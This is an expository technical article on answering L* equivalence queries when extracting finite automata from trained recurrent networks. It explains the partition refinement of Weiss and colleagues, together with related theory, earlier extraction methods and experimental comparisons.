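# Answering L* equivalence queries by refining a partition of a recurrent network's hidden states

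## Recurrent acceptors, L* and the equivalence query

Automaton extraction is the task of finding a finite automaton that classifies sequences the same way as a trained recurrent neural network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores information about earlier symbols in a vector of real numbers. The vector may hold hundreds of values, and nobody can read a rule directly from them. A finite automaton instead uses a list of states and a table of transitions, which a person can draw and check for mistakes.

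One way to obtain such an automaton is to learn it with L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which puts two kinds of query to a teacher. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used a trained network as the teacher, as far as they knew the first use of this style of learning on a given network. They published an extended version under the same title in 2022. A trained network can easily answer one kind of query. The other, the equivalence query, requires the teacher to decide whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it is not, to produce a word that the automaton misclassifies.

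### Acceptors and automata

An RNN acceptor has an initial state h₀, a transition function g(h, x) and a classifier f(h). The initial state is a vector of real numbers. The transition function takes the current vector h and the next input symbol x and returns the next vector, and the classifier takes a vector and returns accept or reject. To classify a word, the acceptor starts from h₀, applies g once for each symbol, and applies f to the final vector. The acceptor's language is the set of words it accepts. A network state is any vector the network can hold.

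The function g depends on the network's design. In the oldest design, the Elman network of 1990, g multiplies the old vector and the input by trained weight matrices, adds the results and a bias, and applies the hyperbolic tangent. The long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Weiss and colleagues used in their experiments, add gates that control how much of the old vector is kept at each step. These differences hardly matter to the extraction method, which treats g and f as black boxes. When a network has several layers, Weiss and colleagues concatenate the vectors of all layers into one network state. For an LSTM, they also include the memory vector it carries alongside its hidden vector.

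A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set Q of states, an initial state in Q, a transition function δ(q, x) that gives the next state for each state q and symbol x, and a set F of accepting states. It reads a word as the acceptor does and accepts the word if its final state is in F. The languages that DFAs accept are the regular languages.

The two definitions differ only in their sets of states. A DFA must have finitely many states, while an RNN acceptor draws its states from a space of real vectors. Both have a fixed start state, one successor for each state and symbol, and one verdict for each state, so an RNN acceptor is also a deterministic state machine, with possibly infinitely many states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) covers both with one definition of a sequential machine. The difference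 can have practical consequences, because some recurrent networks learn to count. Accepting exactly the words with as many a's as b's requires a counter without an upper limit, so no DFA can agree on every word with a network that does this.

Two states of a DFA are equivalent if it accepts the same words from both. A DFA is minimal if no DFA with fewer states accepts the same language. No two states of a minimal DFA are equivalent, so any two have a separating suffix, a word that the automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other. Similarly, two words are equivalent for a language if no continuation puts one in the language and the other outside it. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when this relation sorts all words into finitely many classes. The minimal DFA of a regular language has one state for each class, so it is unique apart from the names of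 its states. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) restates the theorem in its account of L*.

### How L* learns

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed that a learner can identify any regular language exactly by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given word belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether the learner's current hypothesis is correct. If it is not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a word on which the hypothesis and the language differ.

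L* keeps the answers to its membership queries in a table. The table has a row for each prefix in a set and for each one-symbol extension of those prefixes, and a column for each suffix in a second set. The entry for prefix p and suffix s records whether the language contains p followed by s. Both sets initially contain only the empty word. If two rows differ, their prefixes belong to different Myhill-Nerode classes, so when an extension's row matches no row of a prefix in the set, L* adds that extension to the set. Once every extension's row matches that of some prefix in the set, the table is closed and L* can build a hypothesis from it. Each prefix in the set becomes a state, which accepts if the language contains that prefix, and the transition from p on symbol x goes to the state for the prefix whose row matches that of p followed by x.

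An example target is the language of words over the single letter a whose length is a multiple of three. The language contains the empty word but not a, so a becomes a second prefix. It does not contain aa either, so the rows of a and aa are equal and the table is closed. The first hypothesis has two states and accepts only the empty word. A teacher can refute it with the counterexample aaa. L* then adds the suffix a as a second column. The rows of a and aa now differ, because appending a to the first gives aa, which is outside the language, while appending it to the second gives aaa, which is inside. So aa becomes a third prefix, and the next hypothesis has three states and is correct.

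Every counterexample contains a suffix that splits some state in this way. Rivest and Schapire's method, as Stan and colleagues describe it, finds such a suffix by binary search over the counterexample, using a number of membership queries that grows only logarithmically with the counterexample's length.

The extraction method depends on L* always proposing a minimal DFA consistent with the membership answers so far. The hypothesis is minimal because it has one state for each prefix in the set, and these prefixes all have different rows, so any DFA that agrees with the recorded answers needs at least that many states. Any two hypothesis states therefore have a separating suffix, which Weiss and colleagues use to test whether the network also distinguishes them. If the target is regular, L* finishes with the target's minimal DFA, in time polynomial in the number of states, the size of the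 alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. If the network's language is not regular, the sequence of hypotheses may never end.

### Why enumeration fails

The teacher answers a membership query exactly with one forward run of the network. It applies g once per symbol of the word, then applies f once and returns the result.

An equivalence query covers all words, so the teacher cannot answer yes just by testing words one at a time. There are more than a million words of length 20 over a two-letter alphabet, and even if the network and the hypothesis agree on all of them, they may differ on a word of length 21. The teacher also cannot list the network's states and compare them with the hypothesis's states, because the network's states are real-valued vectors that are not divided in advance into finitely many classes.

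Computers store these vectors in a fixed number of bits, so the state set is finite in principle, though a vector of 100 32-bit numbers can still take 2^3200 different values. Finiteness limits how far one would have to search. As the network and hypothesis read a word together, they pass through pairs made of one network state and one hypothesis state. If a pair recurs while they read a counterexample, cutting out the part of the word between the two occurrences leaves a shorter counterexample. So if any counterexample exists, there is one shorter than the number of pairs, but that number is far too large for any search to reach. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, use the same argument for state space models, a newer family of recurrent models whose state update is linear in the old state. They show that if a model with L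 layers, d dimensions and b bits per number accepts at least one word, it accepts one of length at most 2^(2Ldb).

### The difficulty of an exact answer

In 2018 Weiss and colleagues called answering equivalence queries exactly "likely to be intractable" but did not prove it. Theorems exist for several related classes of network, and their results depend largely on the precision of the arithmetic. Many of these theorems address whether a network accepts any word at all. This is the special case of an equivalence query in which the DFA has one state and rejects every word, so any algorithm that answers equivalence queries must also solve it.

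No algorithm solves the problem for networks with unlimited precision. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks with rational weights and a simple piecewise-linear activation can simulate any Turing machine. The networks store a binary string in one hidden unit as a base-4 number, so that the unit works as a stack, and two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine. The slides *Chomsky-Like Neural Network Hierarchy* list a universal network with only 25 neurons, which Indyk constructed in 1995.

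*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) builds on this construction. Its networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and are language models, which assign each word a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. For any Turing machine, the proof builds a network that simulates it, one step per input symbol, with one neuron that stays at 0 until the machine halts. While that neuron is at 0, the network gives the only letter of its alphabet and the end marker a probability of one half each. A one-state probabilistic automaton that always gives these probabilities is therefore equivalent to the network exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide. With a limit on word length, the comparison is decidable but EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for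 it.

The result extends to acceptors by having the classifier accept when the halting neuron reaches 1. The acceptor then accepts some word if and only if the machine halts, so it is undecidable whether a ReLU acceptor in exact arithmetic is equivalent even to the DFA that rejects every word. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether the same holds for sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent activations, which LSTMs and GRUs use.

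They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a language model and a probabilistic automaton assign weights that differ by more than a given amount to some word up to a given length. They extend this result, by a brief argument, to LSTMs, GRUs and networks of finite precision. The proof does not cover the deterministic automata that L* proposes, which limits its relevance to L*. The network in the proof has no memory, and a nondeterministic automaton encodes the whole of the hard logical problem.

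Limiting precision helps only if the number of bits doesn't grow with the input. Alsmann and Lange prove that it is undecidable whether a state space model accepts at least one word, both in exact arithmetic and when the number of bits grows logarithmically with the word's length. Their models read a word that encodes a supposed run of a two-counter machine and check each step. The counters grow no faster than the word, so a logarithmic number of bits can hold them.

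The same question is decidable when the number of bits is constant. For models with diagonal gates, where the input can control how much of each coordinate survives, it is PSPACE-complete with six or more bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable in memory polynomial in the size of the input, and all known algorithms for its hardest problems take exponential time in the worst case. The upper bound comes from guessing a word symbol by symbol while storing only the current state and a step counter. The same procedure would work for an LSTM or GRU in fixed-width arithmetic if it also stored the hypothesis state. Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is still NP-complete when words are limited to n symbols, with n written in unary.

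The oldest results in this group concern networks whose neurons take only the values 0 and 1, with integer weights and thresholds. In *Neural Language Acceptors*, Šíma and Wiedermann (1995) proved that these networks accept only regular languages by turning each global state of the network into a DFA state. The resulting DFA can be exponentially larger than the network. In *Theory of Neuromata*, Šíma and Wiedermann (1998) proved that deciding whether such a network accepts any word is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two such networks are equivalent. Answering an equivalence query can therefore be computationally hard even when the network's language is guaranteed to be regular.

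None of these theorems gives a lower bound for the specific problem Weiss and colleagues face, which is checking whether a DFA is equivalent to an LSTM or GRU acceptor that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. This problem is decidable because the network has finitely many states, but the results for related problems give little reason to expect an efficient exact method.

### Two guesses about one network

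Weiss and colleagues answer the equivalence query approximately. They group the network states into finitely many cells and derive from these a second finite automaton, the abstract automaton, which they compare with the hypothesis as another approximation of the network. Sampling words at random would also give an approximate answer, but it may take long to find a difference when network and hypothesis are similar. If the hypothesis and the abstract automaton disagree on a word, a single forward run of the network on that word shows which is wrong. If the hypothesis is wrong, the word goes back to L* as a counterexample; if the abstract automaton is wrong, the grouping was too coarse, and the method refines it and compares again. Every counterexample that reaches L* is therefore genuine, because the network has classified it. The teacher accepts the hypothesis once the two automata agree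 on every word. However, both automata can misclassify the same word, and Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the two does not guarantee that the hypothesis is equivalent to the network.

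## From a partition of hidden states to a finite automaton

Turning a partition of the network's states into an automaton requires specifying which cells accept and where each input symbol leads from each cell. Weiss and colleagues determine both with an exploration procedure that Omlin and Giles (1996) described in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*.

### Exploring the cells

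Omlin and Giles worked with networks whose N neurons each take values between 0 and 1. They divided each neuron's range into q equal intervals, giving q^N box-shaped cells, and called q the quantisation level. The exploration works with any partition into finitely many cells.

The procedure starts with a queue that holds only the initial state h₀. At each step it takes the next network state h from the queue and looks up its cell. If the cell is new, it becomes a state of the abstract automaton, with h as its representative, and this state is accepting if f(h) accepts. The procedure then computes the successor g(h, x) for every symbol x, records a transition on x to the successor's cell, and adds the successor to the queue. If the cell already has a representative, the procedure drops h. It stops when the queue is empty.

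Omlin and Giles work through an example with two neurons and q = 3, which divides the square of network states into nine cells. The initial state is accepting, and its cell is numbered 1. From there, one of the two input symbols leads back to cell 1 and the other leads to a new cell, 2. Expanding cell 2 adds cells 3 and 4, and later steps add cells 5 and 6. The exploration ends there because every transition now leads to a numbered cell. The other three cells are not part of the automaton. A standard minimisation algorithm then merges equivalent states, and the resulting automaton accepts exactly the words without three 0s in a row.

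The exploration always produces a finite automaton because it expands each cell at most once. Building an automaton with n states takes n applications of g per input symbol, however many vectors the network could hold. The automaton is deterministic because each cell has one representative and each representative has one successor per symbol. These properties don't depend on what the network has learned, so the exploration turns even a network that counts without limit into a DFA, which must be wrong about some words.

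The order of exploration can change the extracted automaton. For example, a network might have a single hidden value that starts at 0, moves to 0.6 if the first symbol is a and to 0.9 if it is b, and stays there whatever follows. If its classifier accepts values above 0.75, the network accepts exactly the words that begin with b. A partition that cuts the range at 0.5 puts 0.6 and 0.9 in the same cell. If exploration starts with a, 0.6 represents that cell, and the automaton rejects every word. If it starts with b, 0.9 represents the cell, and the automaton accepts every word except the empty one.

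Omlin and Giles knew of this effect but expected it to matter little, because minimisation reduces many different automata to the same one. Minimisation does this only when the automata accept the same language, and the two in the example do not. Weiss and colleagues also treat the order as unimportant. They note that a first-in, first-out queue and a fixed alphabet order make the result well defined. The exploration is then a breadth-first search.

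### One representative for a whole cell

For each symbol in a word, the abstract automaton in effect runs the network for one step and then replaces the resulting state with the representative of its cell, which the network itself never does. The replacement is harmless if the two states are equivalent, meaning that the network accepts the same continuations from both. Otherwise, the automaton may classify the word differently from the network.

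For each cell, the exploration guarantees that the automaton and the network agree on one word, the word that led to the cell's representative. Every hidden state on that word's path is itself a representative, so swapping each state for its cell's representative changes nothing, and the automaton classifies the word as the network does. The exploration doesn't guarantee agreement on any other word.

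The automaton and the network would classify every word the same way if any two network states in the same cell had the same classification and every symbol took both to the same next cell. This follows by induction on the length of the word. Testing one vector per cell cannot establish that these conditions hold. In Omlin and Giles's networks, the classification depends only on whether one particular neuron exceeds 0.5. An even q puts a cell boundary at exactly 0.5, so all states in a cell have the same classification, although their successors may still be in different cells. Weiss and colleagues' acceptors classify with a linear function of the top layer's state, whose boundary will usually cut through box-shaped cells.

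The exploration can also miss cells. Omlin and Giles observed that large test sets, especially those with many long words, take a network through many more cells than the extraction visits. The abstract automaton has no states for the unvisited cells, because no representative leads to them.

Their main experiment shows how far an extracted automaton can differ from its network. They took a random minimal DFA with ten states and trained 25 eight-neuron networks on each of five training sets of 50 to 1,000 words. From each network they extracted automata with q from 2 to 10, kept those consistent with the whole training set, and recommended the one with the smallest q. With 1,000 training words, the networks misclassified an average of 4.61% of random words of length 100. The recommended automata misclassified 0.02%, and the other consistent automata misclassified 2.00%.

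The automaton is more accurate than the network it came from, which is excellent for recovering the original language but less useful for answering an equivalence query. If the network misclassifies 4.61% of the words and the automaton only 0.02%, the two must disagree on at least 4.59% of them. L* is learning the network's language, including its mistakes, so its teacher has to find these disagreements.

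### Abstraction in model checking

The cycle of comparing, checking and refining closely resembles a method in model checking, the automatic verification of circuits and programs. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues also group the states of a large system into fewer abstract states, but they connect them by a different rule. Under this rule, called existential abstraction, there is a transition between two abstract states whenever at least one concrete state in the first has a successor in the second. Every run of the real system therefore has a counterpart in the abstract model, so a property that holds on all abstract runs also holds on all real ones. This guarantee requires only that the abstraction never merge states that differ on the basic facts the property mentions.

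However, the abstract model may have runs that the real system lacks. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. They merge green and yellow into one abstract state, "go". Green leads to yellow and yellow to red, so "go" has one transition to itself and another to red. The abstract light can therefore stay at "go" forever, which is a false counterexample to the claim that the real light always returns to red. Their method checks such a counterexample against the real system. If it is spurious, the method finds the shortest initial part that no real run matches and splits the abstract state at the end of that part. Finding the coarsest split that removes the counterexample is NP-hard, so they use a polynomial-time heuristic. On a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, where two earlier tools had failed, the method found a subtle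 error after three refinements.

Omlin and Giles's exploration would give a different model of the same light. It reaches green from red and makes green the representative of "go". Green leads to yellow, which is also in "go", so "go" gets a transition to itself. The exploration then drops yellow because its cell already has a representative, so the transition from "go" to red never appears. The false claim that a green light never turns red therefore holds in this automaton. Existential abstraction rules out this kind of error.

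A positive answer from Clarke and colleagues' method is therefore a proof, which Weiss and colleagues cannot offer when they accept a hypothesis.

Existential abstraction would be hard to apply to a recurrent network because it would require bounds on where g sends every vector in a cell, including vectors the network never reaches. One symbol could also lead from a cell to several others, so a single word might end in both accepting and rejecting cells, but L* needs a single classification for each word.

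Some recent extraction work does use over-approximation, in a more limited way. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, study networks that read real-valued vectors instead of symbols from a finite alphabet. They record runs of the network and arrange them in a tree. Each transition has a box, with an interval for every coordinate, that contains all the recorded inputs that took this transition. Each state also has a box, which contains the hidden states recorded there. The algorithm then merges states whose boxes have centres pointing in similar directions, provided that both accept or both reject.

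The resulting automaton accepts every recorded run that the network accepted. Slimi and colleagues say that it may still accept words that the network rejects, because the boxes are imprecise, and may reject unrecorded words that the network accepts if the sample is too small. They therefore measured both kinds of error. Their test networks had learned the seven Tomita languages, which are small regular languages over 0 and 1 and a long-standing benchmark for extraction. The automata had one to four states and agreed fully with the networks on the test data. They did equally well on versions of the languages with real-valued inputs.

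Slimi and colleagues also describe a test for whether a partition is too coarse, although they partition the inputs rather than the hidden states. If two recorded runs read inputs from the same classes at every step but end with different verdicts, no automaton built on that partition can represent both. The user must then try a finer partition.

### Whether network states cluster

Using one representative per cell is reasonable if the network states that occur form tight, well-separated groups of equivalent states. Omlin and Giles based their method on this hypothesis. They plotted the states of a four-neuron network trained to reject words with three consecutive 0s and found visible clusters, which they took to correspond to the states of the learned automaton. Networks that generalised well tended to have better-separated clusters. The method also relies on continuity, the assumption that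 nearby network states have nearby successors. Even with continuity, a small difference between states can grow with every further symbol. In the experiment with the ten-state automaton, the networks trained on 1,000 words misclassified 0.84% of words up to length 15 but 4.61% at length 100. Omlin and Giles attributed the increase to growing instability of the internal representation.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, examined how such clusters form during training. Their main task was streaming parity, in which a network reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A DFA needs two states for this. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all sequences up to length 10 and extracted an automaton after every pass through the data. To do this, they treated hidden states closer together than a small distance ε as one state.

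The automaton first grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training sequence. At that stage the network had memorised the answers, and its hidden states did not form a small number of clusters. Once the training loss reached zero, the automaton's states merged until it was finite, and the network then correctly classified sequences up to length 10,000.

van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging with a simplified model of two nearby hidden states under gradient descent. The two can merge only if the training data assign the same outputs after both for every continuation. The model also requires C < N·G^(n−m). Here C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, N is the number of continuations in the training data, and G is the scale of the initial weights, which is below 1. The exponent contains n, the length of the shortest continuation, and m, the length of the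 shorter of the two sequences that led to the states. Merging therefore needs enough data and small initial weights, and it happens more readily after longer sequences. The experiments agreed with this. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had the same outputs on every continuation. When there was too little data or the initial weights were too large, networks still fitted the training set but did no better than chance on sequences of length 100.

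This supports the clustering hypothesis only under certain conditions. Perfect accuracy on the training data does not show that a network has a finite set of clusters. Even successful networks keep redundant clusters, because many pairs of equivalent states never merge. The final parity automaton, for example, had far more than two states before minimisation. Redundant clusters do little harm to extraction, since minimisation can merge the extra cells afterwards, but a cell that covers two clusters with different behaviour produces errors. The study used simple recurrent networks with ReLU and, in a further test, hyperbolic tangent activations, and found similar results on tasks defined by random automata. It did not test the LSTMs and GRUs that Weiss and colleagues use.

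### Fixed partitions on 180 networks

In their 2022 paper, Weiss and colleagues compared their refinement method with two ways of fixing a partition in advance. They generated 30 random minimal DFAs, ten with 3 symbols and 5 states, ten with 5 symbols and 5 states, and ten with 3 symbols and 10 states. For each DFA they trained a two-layer LSTM and a two-layer GRU at each of three hidden sizes (50, 100 and 500), which gave 180 networks in 18 groups of ten. Each network trained on 5,000 words of length 1 to 100 and had to classify every prefix correctly. Average accuracy on the target language was at least 99% in 16 of the groups. In the other two, which had hidden size 50 and were trained on ten-state automata, the LSTMs averaged 91% and the GRUs 94%.

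One fixed partition was Omlin and Giles's quantisation with q = 2, the coarsest nontrivial setting, which splits every dimension in half. For LSTMs, the split is at zero because their memory vector is unbounded. Weiss and colleagues stopped this extraction after 500 seconds and accepted incomplete automata, which lack some transitions. They therefore reported coverage, the share of test words that the automaton can process without reaching a missing transition, and measured accuracy only on those words.

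The other partition came from k-means, which sorts points into k clusters around k centres. For each network, they collected the states reached by 5,000 different prefixes from the training set and clustered them with k = 1, 6, 11, ..., 31. They explored each of the seven partitions and kept the automaton that agreed best with the network on a test set of 1,000 words. They set no time limit for this procedure.

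The refinement method had a 30-second time limit. It began with a single cell, split it along up to ten dimensions at the first refinement, and afterwards split one cell at a time with a support-vector classifier. It also tried 100 random words before accepting a hypothesis. The method did much worse without these safeguards. Weiss and colleagues evaluated all the automata against the networks rather than the original DFAs.

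The table gives averages over ten networks for seven of the 18 groups. Accuracy and coverage are for random words of length 100.

| Network and hidden size | Symbols / states of target | Refinement: time, states, accuracy | Halving every dimension: time, states, coverage | k-means: time, states, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 50 | 3 / 5 | 5 s, 5.0, 1.00 | 102 s, 21,359, 1.00 | 22 s, 5.0, 1.00 |
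| GRU, 100 | 3 / 10 | 14 s, 23.3, 1.00 | 500 s, 103,488, 0.34 | 27 s, 10.5, 0.94 |
| GRU, 500 | 3 / 10 | 12 s, 10.0, 1.00 | 502 s, 82,378, 0.00 | 93 s, 10.0, 0.99 |
| LSTM, 50 | 3 / 5 | 7 s, 10.8, 1.00 | 100 s, 16,868, 1.00 | 49 s, 4.5, 0.85 |
| LSTM, 50 | 3 / 10 | 31 s, 67.8, 0.88 | 435 s, 77,538, 0.44 | 53 s, 6.4, 0.65 |
| LSTM, 100 | 3 / 10 | 21 s, 23.4, 0.99 | 501 s, 83,402, 0.32 | 63 s, 12.0, 0.75 |
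| LSTM, 500 | 3 / 10 | 16 s, 10.0, 1.00 | 503 s, 64,720, 0.00 | 251 s, 11.6, 0.89 |

Halving every dimension gives at least 2^50 cells, more than a quadrillion, even for the smallest networks. Extraction with this partition still produced complete and accurate automata for some of these networks, but the automata had tens of thousands of states when five would have been enough. On larger networks and larger targets, extraction ran out of time. Coverage of words of length 1,000 fell to 6% for the GRUs of size 100 with ten-state targets and to 2% for the corresponding LSTMs.

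Accuracy on the covered words was often above 99%, but Weiss and colleagues warn against reading much into this. With so many cells, each network state that the exploration visited may have had its own cell, and the automaton would then only record outputs already obtained from the network. The table's figures for the GRUs of size 500 fit this explanation, and the exploration of these networks was probably little more than an enumeration of short words. Their automata averaged 82,378 states, close to the number of words of length 10 or less over three symbols (88,573), and covered every test word of length 10 but none of length 50.

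K-means had the opposite problem. It produced few cells, and they were sometimes in the wrong places. On GRUs trained on five-state automata it matched refinement, with accuracy between 0.99 and 1.00 at every word length, but it took longer. It did worse than refinement on the ten-state targets and on nearly all the LSTMs. For LSTMs with five-state targets, its accuracy on words of length 100 ranged from 0.80 to 0.98, while refinement reached at least 0.99.

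The limit on k may explain part of this gap. For GRUs of size 100 with ten-state targets, the best k was 31, the largest value tried, for all ten networks, so a higher value might have done better. The limit is a weaker explanation for LSTMs with five-state targets, where the average chosen k was between 18 and 25.5. On a separate LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, Weiss and colleagues tried values of k up to 100 and still obtained an automaton that rejects every word. They did not explain the difference between LSTMs and GRUs. Large values in the LSTM's unbounded memory vector may dominate the distances that k-means uses, but they did not test this.

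Refinement also fell short on the LSTMs of size 50 with ten-state targets, where it typically used up its 30 seconds and returned automata with an average of 68 states and an accuracy of 0.88. It was still more accurate than k-means, which reached 0.65. These networks had learned their languages imperfectly, so a correct automaton for them may need to be much larger than the target.

With either fixed partition, if the extracted automaton misclassifies a word, the user can start again with another q or k, but the misclassified word does not affect where the new boundaries go.

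## Comparing the two automata in parallel and resolving their conflicts

Weiss and colleagues use the abstract automaton's errors to decide where to change the partition, so when the automaton is wrong about a word, the teacher must identify the cell responsible. A standard equivalence test for finite automata would find a word on which the abstract automaton and the hypothesis disagree, but it would not identify the cell. The teacher therefore follows the hypothesis while building the abstract automaton and records which hypothesis state goes with each cell.

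### A map between the states

The comparison relies on a fact about finite automata. Let B be a DFA with start state b₀ and transition function δ, in which every state is reachable, meaning that some word leads to it. Let A be a minimal DFA over the same alphabet, with start state a₀ and transition function δ′. Then A and B accept the same words exactly when there is a function m from the states of B to the states of A such that:

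- m(b₀) = a₀;
- for every state b, b is accepting exactly when m(b) is accepting;
- for every state b and symbol x, m(δ(b, x)) = δ′(m(b), x).

Suppose such a function m exists. It maps B's start state to A's, and the condition on transitions preserves this correspondence after each symbol. So a word that leads B to b leads A to m(b), and these two states either both accept or both reject.

Suppose that A and B accept the same words. For each state b of B, choose a word w that leads B to b, and let m(b) be the state A reaches on w. Then m(b) does not depend on the choice of w. If w₁ and w₂ both lead B to b, then for every suffix s, B either accepts both w₁s and w₂s or rejects both. A does the same, because it accepts the same words as B. The states that A reaches on w₁ and w₂ are therefore equivalent, and in a minimal DFA equivalent states are identical.

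The function m has the required properties. The empty word leads B to b₀ and A to a₀. If a word w leads B to b, both automata accept w or both reject it, so b and m(b) are both accepting or both rejecting. The word wx then leads B to δ(b, x) and A to δ′(m(b), x).

Weiss and colleagues state this fact without proof and omit a necessary condition, that every state of B be reachable. Suppose A has a single state, which is rejecting, while B has a rejecting start state and an unreachable accepting state. Both automata reject every word, but A has no accepting state to match the one in B. The omission does not affect the method, because the exploration creates only cells that it can reach.

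In an equivalence query, B is the abstract automaton and A is the hypothesis, which is always minimal. Several cells may map to the same hypothesis state, because the abstract automaton need not be minimal and may have equivalent cells. But a function maps each cell to only one state, so if a cell would have to map to two, no such function exists and the two automata must disagree on some word.

The map m also covers every hypothesis state, because each state of a minimal DFA is reachable by some word, and m maps the cell reached by that word to the state. The teacher therefore cannot accept a hypothesis with n states until the partition is fine enough to give the abstract automaton at least n cells.

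### The parallel exploration

The teacher tries to build the map during the exploration. For each cell, it records the visitors (the network states found there so far) and an associated hypothesis state (the state the hypothesis had reached when the exploration first entered the cell). For each network state, it records the path, which is the word that led to it.

As Weiss and colleagues describe it in their text, the procedure works as follows:

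1. Find the cell of the initial state h₀. Record h₀ as a visitor with the empty word as its path, associate the hypothesis's start state with the cell, and put h₀ in a first-in, first-out queue.
2. Take the next network state h from the queue, and look up its cell c and the associated hypothesis state a. If f(h) and a give different verdicts, return the path of h as a counterexample.
3. If the exploration has already expanded c, drop h and return to step 2. Otherwise make h the representative of c and expand the cell. For each symbol x, compute the successor h′ = g(h, x), its cell c′ and the next hypothesis state a′ = δ′(a, x), and record a transition from c to c′.
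4. If c′ already has an associated hypothesis state other than a′, resolve the conflict. This produces either a counterexample, which ends the query, or a finer partition. With a finer partition, clear the records and start again from step 1.
5. If there is no conflict, record h′ as a visitor of c′, with the path of h followed by x as its path. Associate a′ with c′ if the cell is new, and put h′ in the queue.
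6. When the queue is empty, accept the hypothesis.

Every recorded path into a cell leads the hypothesis to the cell's associated state. This is true of h₀, and step 4 stops the exploration before any new path can make it false. Step 2 therefore compares how the network and the hypothesis classify the same word.

If the queue empties without a conflict, the associations form the map m. Step 1 matches the start states, step 2 compares each representative's verdict with that of the associated state, and step 4 checks every transition, so the hypothesis and the abstract automaton accept the same words. If they disagree on any word, no such map exists and the exploration must find a conflict, where it can stop without building the rest of the abstract automaton.

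As in the plain exploration, each pass over a fixed partition terminates. A pass that expands k cells adds 1 + k|Σ| network states to the queue, where |Σ| is the alphabet size. The number of passes is not limited by this, since every refinement starts another one.

### Classification conflicts

A classification conflict occurs in step 2 when the network and the hypothesis classify the path of h differently. That path is a counterexample, so the teacher returns it without further checks.

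Weiss and colleagues also define an abstract classification conflict, in which an accepting cell is paired with a rejecting hypothesis state or the reverse. This conflict needs no separate test because a cell has the same classification as its representative, which step 2 has already compared with the hypothesis.

Step 2 also tests network states that the exploration is about to drop, so it can find a counterexample even when the two automata are equivalent. The earlier network that accepts exactly the words beginning with b is an example. Its hidden value is 0.6 after a and 0.9 after b. With a cut at 0.5 and a explored first, the abstract automaton rejects every word. If the hypothesis also rejects every word, comparing the two finished automata shows no difference. But when the exploration takes the state 0.9 with its path b from the queue, the network accepts b and the hypothesis rejects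 it, so the teacher returns b.

### Partition conflicts

A partition conflict occurs when the exploration reaches a cell first by a word w₁ and later by a word w₂, and these words take the hypothesis to different states, a₁ and a₂. The hypothesis and the abstract automaton must then disagree on some word, and the teacher can construct one.

Because the hypothesis is minimal, a₁ and a₂ have a separating suffix s. Weiss and colleagues find it with a breadth-first search over pairs of hypothesis states. The search starts from the pair (a₁, a₂) and applies each symbol to both states, until it reaches a pair in which one state accepts and the other rejects. The symbols along the path to that pair form s. If a₁ and a₂ already differ in this way, s is the empty word.

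The search is small because a hypothesis with n states has only n(n−1)/2 pairs of different states, and the shortest suffix that separates a pair has at most n−2 symbols. The length bound follows from grouping together the states that no suffix of up to j symbols can separate. For j = 0 there are two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. Each increase of j by one splits at least one group until every state is alone, because if one increase splits nothing, no later increase does either. Going from two groups to n therefore takes at most n−2 increases.

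The teacher now considers the words w₁s and w₂s. The hypothesis accepts one and rejects the other, because s was chosen to make it do so. The abstract automaton either accepts both or rejects both, because w₁ and w₂ lead to the same cell and both words continue with s. The two automata therefore disagree on exactly one of the words, and the teacher runs the network on both. The table shows the four possible results when the hypothesis accepts w₁s and rejects w₂s. The opposite case is symmetrical.

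| Network on w₁s | Network on w₂s | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | w₂s is a counterexample |
| rejects | rejects | w₁s is a counterexample |
| rejects | accepts | both words are counterexamples |
| accepts | rejects | the hypothesis is right on both words, and the partition is too coarse |

In the last case, the network accepts s from the state it reached on w₁ and rejects s from the state it reached on w₂. The network is deterministic, so these states are different vectors. They are also inequivalent, so no automaton that agrees with the network on all words can send w₁ and w₂ to the same state. The teacher therefore refines the partition to put the two vectors in different cells.

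If the network classifies both words the same way, the conflict is not evidence against the partition. The two network states may be equivalent, in which case the abstract automaton correctly merges them and the error is in the hypothesis, which separates them.

A cell often already contains several network states when a conflict occurs. The paths to these earlier states all led the hypothesis to a₁, so the hypothesis classifies all of these paths the same way when they are followed by s. The teacher runs the network on all these extended paths and on w₂s. If the network and the hypothesis disagree on any of these words, that word is a counterexample. If they agree on all of them, the new network state differs from every earlier state in the cell, and a single refinement should separate it from all of them. In practice, Weiss and colleagues allow a refinement that separates it from only some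 of them. If the conflict recurs in the next pass, it triggers another refinement.

After a refinement, the exploration starts again with empty records, which often repeats work for no benefit. If the refinement gives the new network state its own cell and leaves all previously visited states where they were, the next pass will proceed exactly as before up to the conflict. Weiss and colleagues' implementation detects such cases, assigns the new state to its new cell and continues from there.

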